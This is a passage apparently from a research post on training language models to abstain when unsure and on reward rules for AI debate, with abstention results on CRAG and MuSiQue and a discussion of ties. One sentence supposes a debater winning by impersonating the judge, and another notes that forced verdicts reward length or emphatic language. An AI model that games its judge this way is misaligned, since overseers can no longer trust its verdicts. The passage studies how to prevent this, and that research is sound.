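Coverage fell more on harder material. On MuSiQue, the same model went from answering 86% of questions to 31%. Its wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9% of all questions, and its correct answers rose slightly, from 12.5% to 15.0%. It still scored just below zero, so it would have done marginally better by never answering.

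Without documents, the training also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's share of correct answers across four datasets, from 22.7% to 18.6%. Its share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. After training, it abstained on the remaining 68.5% of questions.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. For the Llama model on CRAG, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
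|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best because it gives the largest difference between the numbers of correct and wrong answers. But that measure gives abstentions no credit, so it favours the model trained with a reward of 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 points per 100 questions and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best reward depends on how harmful errors are, and here the models' behaviour shifted in the right direction as the reward changed.

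Rewarding "I don't know" more selectively didn't help. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, gave full reward for abstaining. The resulting model did slightly worse on CRAG, perhaps because the list of questions it couldn't answer went out of date as it learned. Another way to train models to abstain more is to discourage excess reasoning, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did.

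All this relied on an answer key. In a debate, the judge decides whether Alice gets 1 or −1, so she would learn to abstain when she expects to lose. Losing is the same as being wrong only if the judge is reliable. If Alice could win by impersonating the judge, she would have no reason to say "unknown", however little she knew.

### Forcing a choice or permitting a tie

Forcing the judge to pick a winner keeps the game simple, because one side's gain is the other's loss, the debaters can't agree to draw, and every debate produces a reward. If the judge's guesses are unbiased, they add noise that averages out over many debates. Judges seldom declare ties even when allowed to, so allowing them might achieve little. The only reported attempt to train debaters with draws showed no benefit.

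The argument for declaring a tie is that judges' guesses on undecidable questions are usually biased. If the court register is closed, nothing Alice or Bob can truthfully say will settle whether the supplier faces a lawsuit. Forcing the judge to pick a winner then rewards whatever else sways the judge, such as length or emphatic language.

A third possibility is to leave tied debates out of training, so that neither side gains or loses. This avoids rewarding a guess, but a losing debater still does better if its debate is discarded than if it is penalised. It also removes the hardest questions from training, much as leaving out abstentions removes those questions from measured accuracy.

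Debaters can be rewarded under one rule and the result reported under another. A judge could vote several times, with the average vote setting the debaters' reward, while the user sees "unresolved" whenever the votes are close or the deciding evidence is unavailable. In training, the most worrying cases are when the judge is confident for bad reasons, because no rule about ties applies to them. Including some questions the designers know are unanswerable would help find these cases, since any firm verdict on such a question must be a mistake.
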